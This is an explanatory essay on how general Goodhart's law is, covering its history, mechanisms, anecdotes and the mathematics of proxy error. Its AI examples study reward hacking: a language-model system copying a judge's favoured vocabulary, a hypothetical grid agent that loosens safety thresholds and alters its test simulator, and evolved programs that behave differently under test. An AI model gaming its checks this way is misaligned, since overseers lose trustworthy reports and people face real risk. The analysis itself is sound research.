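# How general proxy failure from overoptimisation is, and what makes it more or less likely

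## What proxy failure is, and what it would mean for it to be general

Proxy failure happens when people or machines work to raise a measurable stand-in (the proxy) for some goal (the target), and the target does not keep pace. For example, a university that wants good research might use citation counts as a proxy, and an AI developer that wants helpful answers might train a language model to score well with a second model that grades its answers. Economists, social scientists and AI researchers have described many such arrangements going wrong, usually under the name "Goodhart's law". It is much less clear how widely the law holds, because the famous cases may be famous for having gone badly and may not be typical of what happens when somebody optimises a proxy.

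### Shortfall, plateau and reversal

Suppose a school wants its pupils to be good at mathematics. Nobody can observe that directly, so the school sets an exam and judges pupils by their marks. Skill at mathematics is the target, whether or not anyone can measure it, and the exam mark is the proxy. The error is the gap between the two for a given pupil, once both are on the same scale. It can come from a lucky guess or from long practice with the way this exam words its questions. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the school selects or changes things to raise marks. A teacher who revisits a weak topic applies a little of it, while a school that pays teachers by their pupils' marks applies a lot.

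Suppose the teachers begin by going over the topics that the class found hard. The average mark rises by ten points, six from better mathematics and four from familiarity with the exam. This is a *shortfall*, where the target improves by less than the proxy. Then the teachers drill past papers. Marks rise another ten points but the pupils' mathematics doesn't improve, which is a *plateau*. Finally, the school drops geometry because the exam seldom covers it. Marks rise again, but the pupils now know less mathematics than they did a term ago. This is a *reversal*, or overoptimisation in the narrow sense. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models.

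People use "Goodhart's law" for shortfalls, plateaus and reversals, though each calls for a different response. A school with a shortfall should carry on and discount its results. A school on a plateau is wasting effort, and after a reversal it would do better to stop or go back. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, draw part of this distinction. Under their "weak" law, over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and under their "strong" law it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a third label, "benign".

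Proxy failure can be serious even without a reversal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language-model system in commercial use whose standing instructions were revised. The new instructions raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the automated judge favoured. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change, so anyone watching only the pass rate would have thought the system had greatly improved.

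### Where the law comes from

In 1970 the Bank of England published work by Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, that found a stable relationship between the amount of money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting direct controls on credit, since a stable relationship meant that interest rates alone could control the money supply. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, though it held for a narrower one. Goodhart (1997), in the memoir *Whither Now?*, recalls that the same thing happened in most developed countries, and that the measure which failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen to watch. At a conference in 1975 he summed this up in what he calls a "jocular footnote": a statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed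 upon it for control purposes". The cause is disputed even in the original British case. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, whereas Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the new rules, which set banks competing for deposits. Comparisons across countries give his 1975 claim some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites 1985 work by Andersen in which the money measure each country targeted behaved differently from the measures it didn't target.

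The American social scientist Donald Campbell independently arrived at a broader version. Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper, states two laws in one sentence. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. His police example illustrates both. Departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes could make the figure inaccurate by leaving complaints unrecorded. They could also distort the justice process by arranging lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to a series of unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. Campbell calls his evidence "predominantly anecdotal".

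The best-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open research, she was writing about examination performance. Her "target" is a number to hit, which is the proxy, not the underlying goal. Her sentence, like Goodhart's, is about the measure losing its value as a measure. Neither implies that the underlying goal gets worse, and only the second half of Campbell's law comes close to implying that.

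### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from its target, and note that several often operate at once.

The *regressional* mechanism requires only noise. If the proxy equals the target plus a random error, the options with the highest proxy scores tend to be both good and lucky, so on average they turn out worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, so a team of very tall recruits will beat a random one, but it will not be the best team available. The same work calls this the easiest form to beat and says to "just use Bayes", which means marking each score down by as much as its known unreliability warrants. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental and write that "it cannot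 be avoided". In their model, though, the error is normally distributed noise and a higher score still goes with a better expected result, so the unavoidable effect is that results fall short of high scores on average.

In the *extremal* mechanism, optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. This can happen when a simplified model is accurate only near the values already observed. Suppose a field yields 10s − s², where s is the number of bags of fertiliser. A farmer who has tried only amounts close to one bag sees yield rising by about eight units a bag and fits the straight line 8s + 1. At two bags the line predicts 17 and the field yields 16. At five bags the prediction is 41 and the yield is 25, the field's maximum. At nine bags the prediction is 73 and the yield is 9. Beyond five bags, more fertiliser lowers the yield, even though the farmer's observations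 were correct and contained no noise. Extremal failure can also happen when the system enters a different regime. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can stand, so that a given reading goes with far more damage than in ordinary weather. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failure harder to foresee than regressional failure, because the change can be sharp.

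The *causal* mechanism appears when somebody intervenes on a system instead of choosing among the options it already offers. For example, a planner with an accurate map of wind speeds builds many windmills in the windiest area, and the windmills slow the wind. The planner understood the relationship correctly, but building the windmills changed it. A cruder example is a teacher who alters the grades in the register, which raises the proxy without affecting learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long. A reward model (a model trained on people's preferences to score outputs) may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting on its score yields longer answers that are no better. The borders between the categories are not firm, and this example would not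 count as causal by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions because it involves selection without intervention.

The *adversarial* mechanism requires a second party with goals of its own. The standard illustration is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant hedge the story with the word "supposed", and Campbell has a better-documented case from Texarkana, where a school programme paid outside contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to items that would be on the final test. The payment itself created the contractors' motive, and Manheim and Garrabrant separate this from cases where the other party already had an aim and exploits a selection rule that it knows is coming. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect to capture adversarial effects, because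 its models in 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and it warned that its measured curves might break down for stronger models.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for how general the law is. If every disappointment due to noise counts as an instance of Goodhart's law, the law holds nearly everywhere but is mild. Without those cases the law is more alarming, but we need evidence of how often it applies.

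### Measuring optimisation pressure

Whether any of these mechanisms makes a proxy fail depends on how hard someone optimises, so researchers need a way to measure this. For language models they usually use KL divergence, which measures how far an optimised policy has moved from the policy it started as. A policy is a rule for how an agent acts, or how a model answers, in each situation. To calculate KL divergence, researchers divide each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, take the natural logarithm, and average over the answers that the new policy gives. The result is measured in nats. An unchanged policy scores zero, and a policy that makes all the answers it still gives about 2.7 times as likely as before has moved one nat.

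The simplest optimiser to put on this scale is best-of-n: draw n answers from the model, score each with the proxy, and keep the highest. No training takes place, yet the answers that come out differ from the model's ordinary ones, by

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Let u be an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the worst the model would give to 1 for the best. An ordinary draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The winner of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, since any of the n can win and the other n − 1 must rank below it. The KL divergence is therefore the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over winners, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

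Ten draws give about 1.4 nats, a thousand give 5.9 and a million give 12.8, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many draws as the one before. The formula is exact only when answers never tie. In general it is an upper bound, a result that Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues. For example, a model with just two equally likely answers can never move more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws are taken.

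KL divergence measures how far an optimiser has moved from its starting point, which doesn't determine how much damage it has done. Wahi points out that an optimiser may move a long way in a direction where the proxy stays accurate, while a small step can reach a nearby exploit.

### An imperfect proxy that does no harm

Suppose the exam board adds ten marks to every paper by mistake. Every score is now wrong, and the ranking of pupils is exactly what it was. Wahi makes the point in general form: if the proxy equals the target plus a constant, best-of-n picks the same answer that it would have picked with the target itself, at any n, and more samples cannot cause a systematic decline. The same goes for a proxy that is always double the target, even though its error then grows without limit as the options improve. (The ten marks would matter to someone comparing scores with a fixed pass mark.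 They do not matter to someone choosing the best.)

The size of the error therefore matters much less than whether it changes the ranking of the options, especially those near the top, from which a strong optimiser chooses. Wahi also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of optimisers that select among finished answers. In that analysis, as optimisation increases, the target can keep improving, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and later recover, depending on the conditions.

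### Three things "general" could mean

A person who calls proxy failure general might mean that it *can* happen in any domain. This is the easiest version to support, because it needs only one well-documented case per domain, and an anecdote will do. Campbell suggests that the problem "may be a universal one", citing a literature on Soviet factories, which operated under a very different economic system from the American agencies he knew. Nail factories with a weight quota made the largest nails, and those with a quota for number made the smallest. Yohan John and colleagues go further and propose a unified account for social and biological systems. A domain would be evidence against the claim if people had optimised a proxy hard for a long time, with someone checking the target separately, and had found no failure of any kind.

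Someone who calls proxy failure general might also mean that it *usually* happens. Anecdotes are very weak evidence for this, however many there are, because people rarely write up indicators that kept working. Testing the claim requires a set of proxies that somebody chose without knowing how they turned out, each with an independent measure of the target. Andersen's comparison of targeted and untargeted money measures has something of this design, although a measure can behave differently without failing. Campbell himself gives a reason to doubt that failure is usual. He names the census and the cost-of-living index as indicators that "seem relatively immune to distortion", and recommends studying the institutions that produce them. He attributes the census's apparent resistance to the fact that politicians had made little use of it until shortly before he wrote. That explanation does not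 apply to the cost-of-living index, which he lists among the indicators already in regular political use.

The strongest meaning is that proxy failure *must* happen under enough pressure. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that the problem is in some forms "not only common, but unavoidable". The argument for unavoidability in his paper with Garrabrant concerns regressional error, and it establishes a shortfall but gives no reason to expect a reversal. Failure is not inevitable for every imperfect proxy, since the exam with ten extra marks is a counterexample. Any true version of the claim has to state its conditions, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang do when they prove that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur.

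A proof of a claim like this can establish what follows from its conditions, but someone still has to find out whether real proxies meet those conditions and whether real optimisers ever apply that much pressure. Experiments help answer these questions if they raise the pressure in steps and measure the target separately at each step. But an experiment that finds no reversal by six nats doesn't show whether one would occur at twelve.

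## What anecdotes and lists of cases can show

Many people first hear of proxy failure through a story about a government that paid for dead cobras and ended up with more cobras. One true story of this kind is enough to show that a proxy can fail, so it matters whether the story is true. Two other popular stories are about rats in Hanoi and nails in the Soviet Union. The evidence is good for the rats, patchy for the nails and very thin for the cobras.

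### Cobras, rats and nails

In the usual version of the cobra story, British officials in Delhi offer cash for dead cobras, and residents start breeding them. When the officials find out and cancel the bounty, the breeders release their worthless snakes into the city. Le Breton's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024) says the German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in a 2001 book, and finds little evidence for the story. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls it apocryphal.

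Snake bounties did exist in British India. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* uses colonial newspapers and government records to trace one in Madras, where the government began paying two annas for each dead venomous snake in 1872. The monthly count rose from 74 snakes in March 1872 to 425,057 in March 1873. That May, the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. The society attributes the change to cost, as the year's bill had reached £15,728. A newspaper report in September 1873 mentioned an allegation that people bred cobras for the money, but cast doubt on it because the uncultivated land held so many wild snakes that the catch seemed unlimited.

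Officials took the idea seriously anyway. In 1877 the Bombay government argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no case of it. Ten years later it consulted the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary called breeding in captivity "highly improbable". He suspected the rumour came from people who found snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. In 1891 Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser on India, wrote that venomous snakes grow too slowly for breeding to pay.

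The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The society rescues snakes and wants people to drop the phrase "cobra effect". The lack of records also can't prove that nobody bred cobras. Still, the allegations it quotes concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal, not Delhi, and none mentions anyone releasing snakes, which is what would make the story a reversal.

Archival records support the Hanoi story. In 1995 the historian Michael Vann opened a file in the French colonial archives and found about a hundred forms with daily counts of dead rats from April to July 1902. He told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that the counts rose from a few hundred a day to more than 20,000 and then fell to zero, and that nothing in the file explained why. He pieced the rest together from other archives, memoirs and medical records, as he told Gilbert (2018) in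 *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. French officials feared plague, and rats had infested the city's new sewers. The city paid about a cent per rat and asked for only the tail, because officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall. After about three months, officials noticed living rats without tails. They then found farms outside Hanoi where people bred rats for the bounty, and a black market that brought in rats from across northern Vietnam.

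This is good evidence that people gamed the proxy, but weaker evidence about the target, which was fewer rats and less plague. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* describes weeks with no noticeable change in either, which would be a plateau. In the same article, Vann says the spending was increasing the number of rats, which would be a reversal. Neither claim is backed by a count of living rats. The accounts also differ on whose kills the forms record. Saigoneer credits the peak of 20,114 kills in a day to hired rat-catchers, before the city opened the bounty to everyone, whereas Vann's summary to Franceschini attributes hundreds of thousands of apparent kills to the bounty. The rise and fall of the daily counts therefore cannot show how much of the total was fraud.

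The nail factories that Campbell mentions are harder to verify. The Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon, apparently in 1954, in which a factory meets its whole quota with one gigantic nail hanging from a crane. In 1957 *Newsweek* reported as fact that a factory at Kuibyshev on the Volga had made only small nails when its quota was set by number, and only large ones after the quota changed to weight. That report may describe a real factory or repeat a joke already going round.

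There is better evidence that Soviet quotas distorted production in general than there is for the nail story. The economist Alec Nove, in his 1969 history of the Soviet economy, described steel sheet that was too heavy because the plan was in tons, and lorries that made useless journeys to fulfil plans in ton-kilometres. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained in 1959 about heavy chandeliers, which were also the result of plans set by weight. Nove called such examples "semi-anecdotal". They make it very likely that quotas distorted production, but they don't show what share of Soviet output was useless.

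### Collections of AI cases

AI researchers can usually rerun a program with a different objective and see whether the behaviour goes away, which is impossible for a historical case like the 1902 Hanoi rat bounty. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind keep a public list of examples of what they call specification gaming, where a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The list had about 60 entries by 2020. In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues published a similar collection of first-hand stories from researchers who evolve computer programs and simulated creatures.

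One of the best-known entries on Krakovna's list is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The target was to finish the race quickly, but the proxy was the game's score, which players earn by hitting objects along the course, not by completing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same three objects each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average. OpenAI suggested remedies, such as learning from human demonstrations, but did not include a repaired agent in its account.

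Lehman and colleagues retell an older case that does include the repair. In the 1990s Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that walked, selecting them by their average speed over the ground in a fixed time. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling covered ground quickly. Sims then gave each creature time to collapse before the measurement began, so falling no longer raised its score.

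Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The proxy was speed in the test, and the target was no increase in speed in the main population. Speeds levelled off for a while and then began to climb. The test always used the same inputs, so mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed it, then copied quickly in the main population. Ofria made the test inputs random, like those in the main population, which helped but did not stop the climb. The surviving mutants now performed speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, depending on the random inputs, so some of them passed the test by luck. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line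 of descent in the main population and deleting the fast ones there.

Cases like these show that a proxy can fail, and they are much stronger evidence than the cobra story because we can inspect the mechanism. We can also test the explanation by fixing the proxy. If Sims's creatures scored well because they fell, then removing the gain from falling should remove the behaviour, and it did. The problem also occurs with more than one kind of algorithm, since the boat came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and the creatures came from simulated evolution.

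### The missing denominator

None of this shows how often proxies fail. Krakovna's list includes only the failures people reported. Researchers do not send her a report when a program does what they wanted, and nobody records the total number of cases in which somebody optimised a proxy.

Suppose that 10,000 teams each optimise a proxy. If 200 of them (2%) run into a failure and half of those write it up, readers get a list of 100 failures. If 5,000 (50%) fail but only one in fifty writes it up, readers also get a list of 100, even though failure is 25 times as common.

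A few published successes would not solve the problem. In the world with a 2% failure rate, suppose that one in 200 of the 9,800 successful teams publishes an account of how well its proxy worked. That puts 49 successes beside the 100 failures, so about two-thirds of the published cases are failures. More generally, if a fraction *f* of projects fail, and teams write up failures with probability *a* and successes with probability *b*, then

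$$\text{share of failures among published cases} = \frac{fa}{fa + (1-f)b}.$$

This share equals the true rate *f* only if teams are equally likely to publish failures and successes. In a list that accepts only failures, *b* is zero and the share is 100%, whatever the true rate.

The lists also omit failures, so failure is not necessarily rarer than they suggest. Lehman and colleagues complain that researchers tend to treat these surprises as obstacles, fix the bug and leave the episode out of the paper. Other failures go unnoticed because nobody measures the target separately. A burning boat going in circles is obviously a failure, but a system that delivers two-thirds of the improvement its score implies looks like a success. The lists therefore probably overrepresent spectacular reversals relative to ordinary shortfalls.

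Colonial bounties have the same problem, because the cobra story is told without mention of the other schemes. An 1878 survey by Fayrer lists rewards for snakes in nine regions of India and also records bounties on tigers, leopards, wolves, bears and hyenas. Friends of Snakes Society found no comparable allegation that people bred tigers or wolves for the reward. Estimating how often bounties backfire would require including all of these schemes and checking, for each, whether fewer people died.

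### Whether repairs carry over to larger systems

Sims and Ofria both fixed their problems, and nobody was harmed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most published examples of reward hacking are likewise benign, and that designers can typically resolve the issue by modifying the objective. For the first claim they cite three earlier works, including one by Krakovna and colleagues, but give no count of cases.

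The observation fits the cases above, but selection also affects it. Researchers can only write up exploits they noticed, and they can often remove one once they understand it well enough to describe it. Exploits that nobody noticed go unreported and unfixed. Many of the published cases also come from games and simulators, where even a terrible outcome wastes little more than computing time.

Marklund and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold for much more capable systems. They imagine an electricity company that puts a coding agent in charge of its grid software and rewards it for reducing outages and passing regular simulator tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so outages fall, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. It scores well on both measures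 while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent would be much less dangerous here, because it would struggle to write changes that the company's engineers would accept.

The example is hypothetical, but comparing it with the small cases shows two reasons they were easy to repair. Ofria could see copying speeds rise in the main population, while the grid agent has altered the simulator that might have exposed the problem. Ofria could also be wrong and try again. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after identifying it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to identify in advance. They prove a theorem to that effect for sufficiently capable agents under stated conditions.

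Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reach a similar view through a different argument. Any practical score simplifies a complicated goal, so very different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a flawed grader may score a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated one equally. Teaching the grader to tell those two apart would not fix the other cases where good and bad behaviour score the same, and a stronger optimiser is better at finding them. Wang and colleagues therefore call ad-hoc patches insufficient and warn that a harmless shortcut in a test can become a massive failure in complex real-world work. They present this account as a hypothesis, and it does not predict how often such failures will happen.

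There are also reasons to expect repairs to keep working. A system with millions of users has far more people who might spot an exploit than a laboratory experiment does, and its developer can change the objective after release. Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies when the designer specifies the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest that a designer who keeps updating the reward should do better, but leave open when that would be enough to avoid a catastrophe.

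## Theory: a proxy that equals the target plus an error

The simplest mathematical model of a proxy is

$$M = G + X,$$

where M is the proxy, G is the target and X is the error. The equation assumes nothing by itself, because any two quantities differ by something and we can call that difference X. Its predictions come from assumptions about the error, mainly how often it takes extreme values and whether it depends on the target. Under some assumptions, optimising the proxy raises the target without limit. Under others, it drives the target down without limit.

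### Normal errors and the optimizer's curse

Suppose G and X are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 and s². An option has a proxy score of m, and we want to know what target value to expect. If its target value is g, its error must be m − g, so the probability density of g given m is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{g^2}{2} - \frac{(m-g)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

Collecting the terms in g gives a normal distribution with mean

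$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{1+s^2}.$$

If the target and the error have equal variances, an option with a proxy score of 4 has an expected target value of 2, because on average half of its score is error. If the error variance is a quarter of the target variance, the expected target value is 3.2. Statisticians call this shortfall regression to the mean.

The error makes the chosen option's target value fall short of its proxy score, on average, at every level of optimisation. Suppose the target and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The top scorer among 1,000 options then has an expected score of 4.6 and an expected target value of 2.3. Choosing on the target directly would have given 3.2. Drawing more options raises all three figures.

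The same arithmetic explains why carefully chosen projects tend to disappoint. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the figures for this effect, which the pair had named the year before. If three projects are all worth zero and an analyst estimates each with an unbiased error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst is disappointed by 0.85 on average. Disappointment shrinks slowly as the projects' true values move apart. With true values one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average, compared with the 0.22 reported in the original paper.

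Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, a distribution of how good such options usually are, and ranking options by the resulting average, called the posterior mean. The formula m/(1 + s²) is an example. Commenters on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* discuss when this method changes the decision. If all the errors have the same variance, the ranking stays the same and the analyst just expects less. If the variances differ, the choice can change. For example, a project that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 1 has a posterior mean of 1.25, so it ranks below one that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, which has a posterior mean of 1.6.

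If the prior and the error variances are right, the disappointment disappears on average, but they are hard to get right. With an error variance of 1, a score of 4 implies a target of 2 if targets have a variance of 1, and 3.2 if they have a variance of 4. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic for funding decisions where the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. For online product experiments, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that results are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim, such as an accurate estimate for the winner or little regret about the choice.

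### Why normal variables never produce a reversal

Now let the error depend on the target, but keep the two jointly normal. Write a for the variance of the target, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. Then

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The numerator is the covariance of target and proxy, and the denominator is the variance of the proxy. The expected target is therefore a linear function of the proxy, and it slopes upwards whenever the two are positively correlated. Because the function is linear, selecting harder on the proxy cannot cause a reversal.

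*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* derives this slope and notes that it can exceed 1 if the covariance is very negative. This happens when c is below −b. For example, a cautious grader might give every answer half the points it deserves. Each extra point from that grader then corresponds to two extra points of quality, so there is no shortfall.

### A rare, large error

The result changes when the error isn't normal. Suppose a grader scores answers perfectly except for a bug that adds 100 points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality. Quality has a standard normal distribution, and we use best-of-n.

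As long as no inflated answer turns up among the n draws, the grader picks the best answer. Once one turns up, it wins, and its quality is that of a random answer, which is zero on average. If several turn up, the best of those wins. Let K be the number of inflated answers, and let $e_k$ be the expected quality of the best of k random answers. The winner's expected quality is then

$$P(K=0)\,e_n + \sum_{k \ge 1} P(K=k)\,e_k.$$

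| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of an inflated answer | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 6.6 | 86% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | over 99.9% | 3.2 |

Quality peaks at about 150 draws, bottoms out at about 2,600 and doesn't regain its earlier peak until roughly 55,000. It recovers because the inflated answers all have the same bonus, so the grader ranks them correctly against each other. A million draws contain about 1,000 inflated answers, so the selected answer is only as good as the best of about 1,000 draws.

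Posterior-mean scoring would fix the ranking completely, because somebody who knew about the bug would subtract 100 from any score near 100. But they would have to know about it, and a test on 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of including no inflated answers.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to classify every curve that best-of-n can produce. They order all possible answers by proxy score and look at whether the expected target rises or falls with the score at each end. If it rises at both ends, more draws always raise the target. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the target improves and then declines. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, the target declines and then recovers, which they call "reward grokking". If it falls at both ends, any optimisation lowers the target.

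They also state a theorem that the target can change direction at most once as n grows, which would make these four shapes the only possible ones. The buggy grader is a counterexample, since quality rises, falls and rises again. The theorem requires a bounded target, but capping quality at plus or minus 10 meets that condition and leaves the table unchanged. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

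A weaker version is true. Let r(u) be the expected target at rank u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The winner's expected target is $r(1) - \int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^n\,du$, and its rate of change with n is

$$\int_0^1 r'(u)\,(-\log u)\,u^n\,du.$$

As n grows, this integral puts more weight on the top ranks, so the target can change direction at most as many times as r(u) does along the ranking. With the buggy grader, r(u) rises through the ordinary answers, drops where the inflated ones begin and then rises among them, so the target can change direction twice. Khalaf and colleagues' four shapes are therefore the full list only when r(u) changes direction at most once.

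They suggest measuring the target for a sample of answers and stopping at the peak. They also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but favours high scores. In one test, they made the proxy wrong for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 draws onwards, the tuned method beat ordinary best-of-n by around 10%. Tuning that assumes a single turning point could settle on the wrong point if there are two.

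### Heavy and light tails

The bug can never add more than 100 points, but some errors have no upper limit. For those, how quickly large values become rare matters most. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive t. Pareto distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

The tails of the distributions determine how a high total usually comes about. If two independent standard normal quantities add up to 10, a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 and 0. A high proxy score therefore usually reflects both a high target value and a large error. If two independent Pareto quantities whose densities fall as $x^{-3}$ add up to 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 16,000 times as likely as 50 and 50. One quantity then usually makes up nearly the whole total,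 and if the error has the heavier tail, that quantity is almost always the error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several cases with errors independent of the target. In the first, the target g is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with mean 1/λ. Given a score m above 1, the density of g is proportional to $e^{-\lambda(m-g)} = e^{-\lambda m}e^{\lambda g}$. The factor $e^{-\lambda m}$ is the same for every g, so the distribution of g is the same for every m above 1. The expected target therefore plateaus exactly, at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1.

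With a power-law error, the expected target rises and then falls as the score increases. Suppose the error's density is proportional to $x^{-3.5}$ above a minimum of 0.01. Options that score just above 1 have an expected target close to 1. The expected target falls to 0.69 at a score of 2 and 0.53 at a score of 11, and it approaches 0.5, the average without selection, at still higher scores. An error of 11 is not much less likely than one of 10, so such a high score gives almost no information about the target. These scores are very rare, with only about one option in 230,000 scoring above 2 and one in 36 million scoring above 11.

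If the target also follows a power law and its tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the target among the top scorers. With log-normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results suggest that the proxy becomes a better guide, then a worse one, then a better one again, though they caution that the computations may be unreliable.

They also warn that if proxy and target have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to heavy-tailed errors. If proxy and target are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, the expected target value never starts to fall as selection tightens, so we can tell little from the correlation alone about how strictly it is safe to select.

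Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general results about accepting only options above a proxy threshold as that threshold rises. If the error is independent of the target, heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the target, the expected target value of the accepted options returns to what it would be without selection. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the target has no upper bound, that expected value rises without limit.

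The first outcome is called "catastrophic Goodhart", though it only means that average quality returns to where it started. If the error is independent of quality, selection can't push the average any lower. A better option needs a smaller error in its favour to pass the threshold, so passing is never evidence of low quality. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n, which is why the buggy grader's winners never averaged below zero.

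### Training with a KL penalty

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence, hoping to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an enormous average reward and almost no KL divergence, but their average target value is no better than before training.

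The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of outcomes above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because each of those outcomes is worth more than t. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed error, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t rises. The penalty doesn't shrink for an exponential error, because the logarithm is then proportional to t.

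If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², one answer in a million has an error above 1,000, and the errors in those answers average 2,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 20 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the original policy. If the threshold is a million instead, a policy that gives answers above it once in 100,000 times also gains about 20 points, but with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. In both cases, nearly all the answers are as good or bad as before training.

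The theorem proves that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. An answer that the original model would give once in a trillion tries may never come up during training. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on the training process, and note that a bounded reward rules the problem out. But capping rewards has a drawback if large values are real. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

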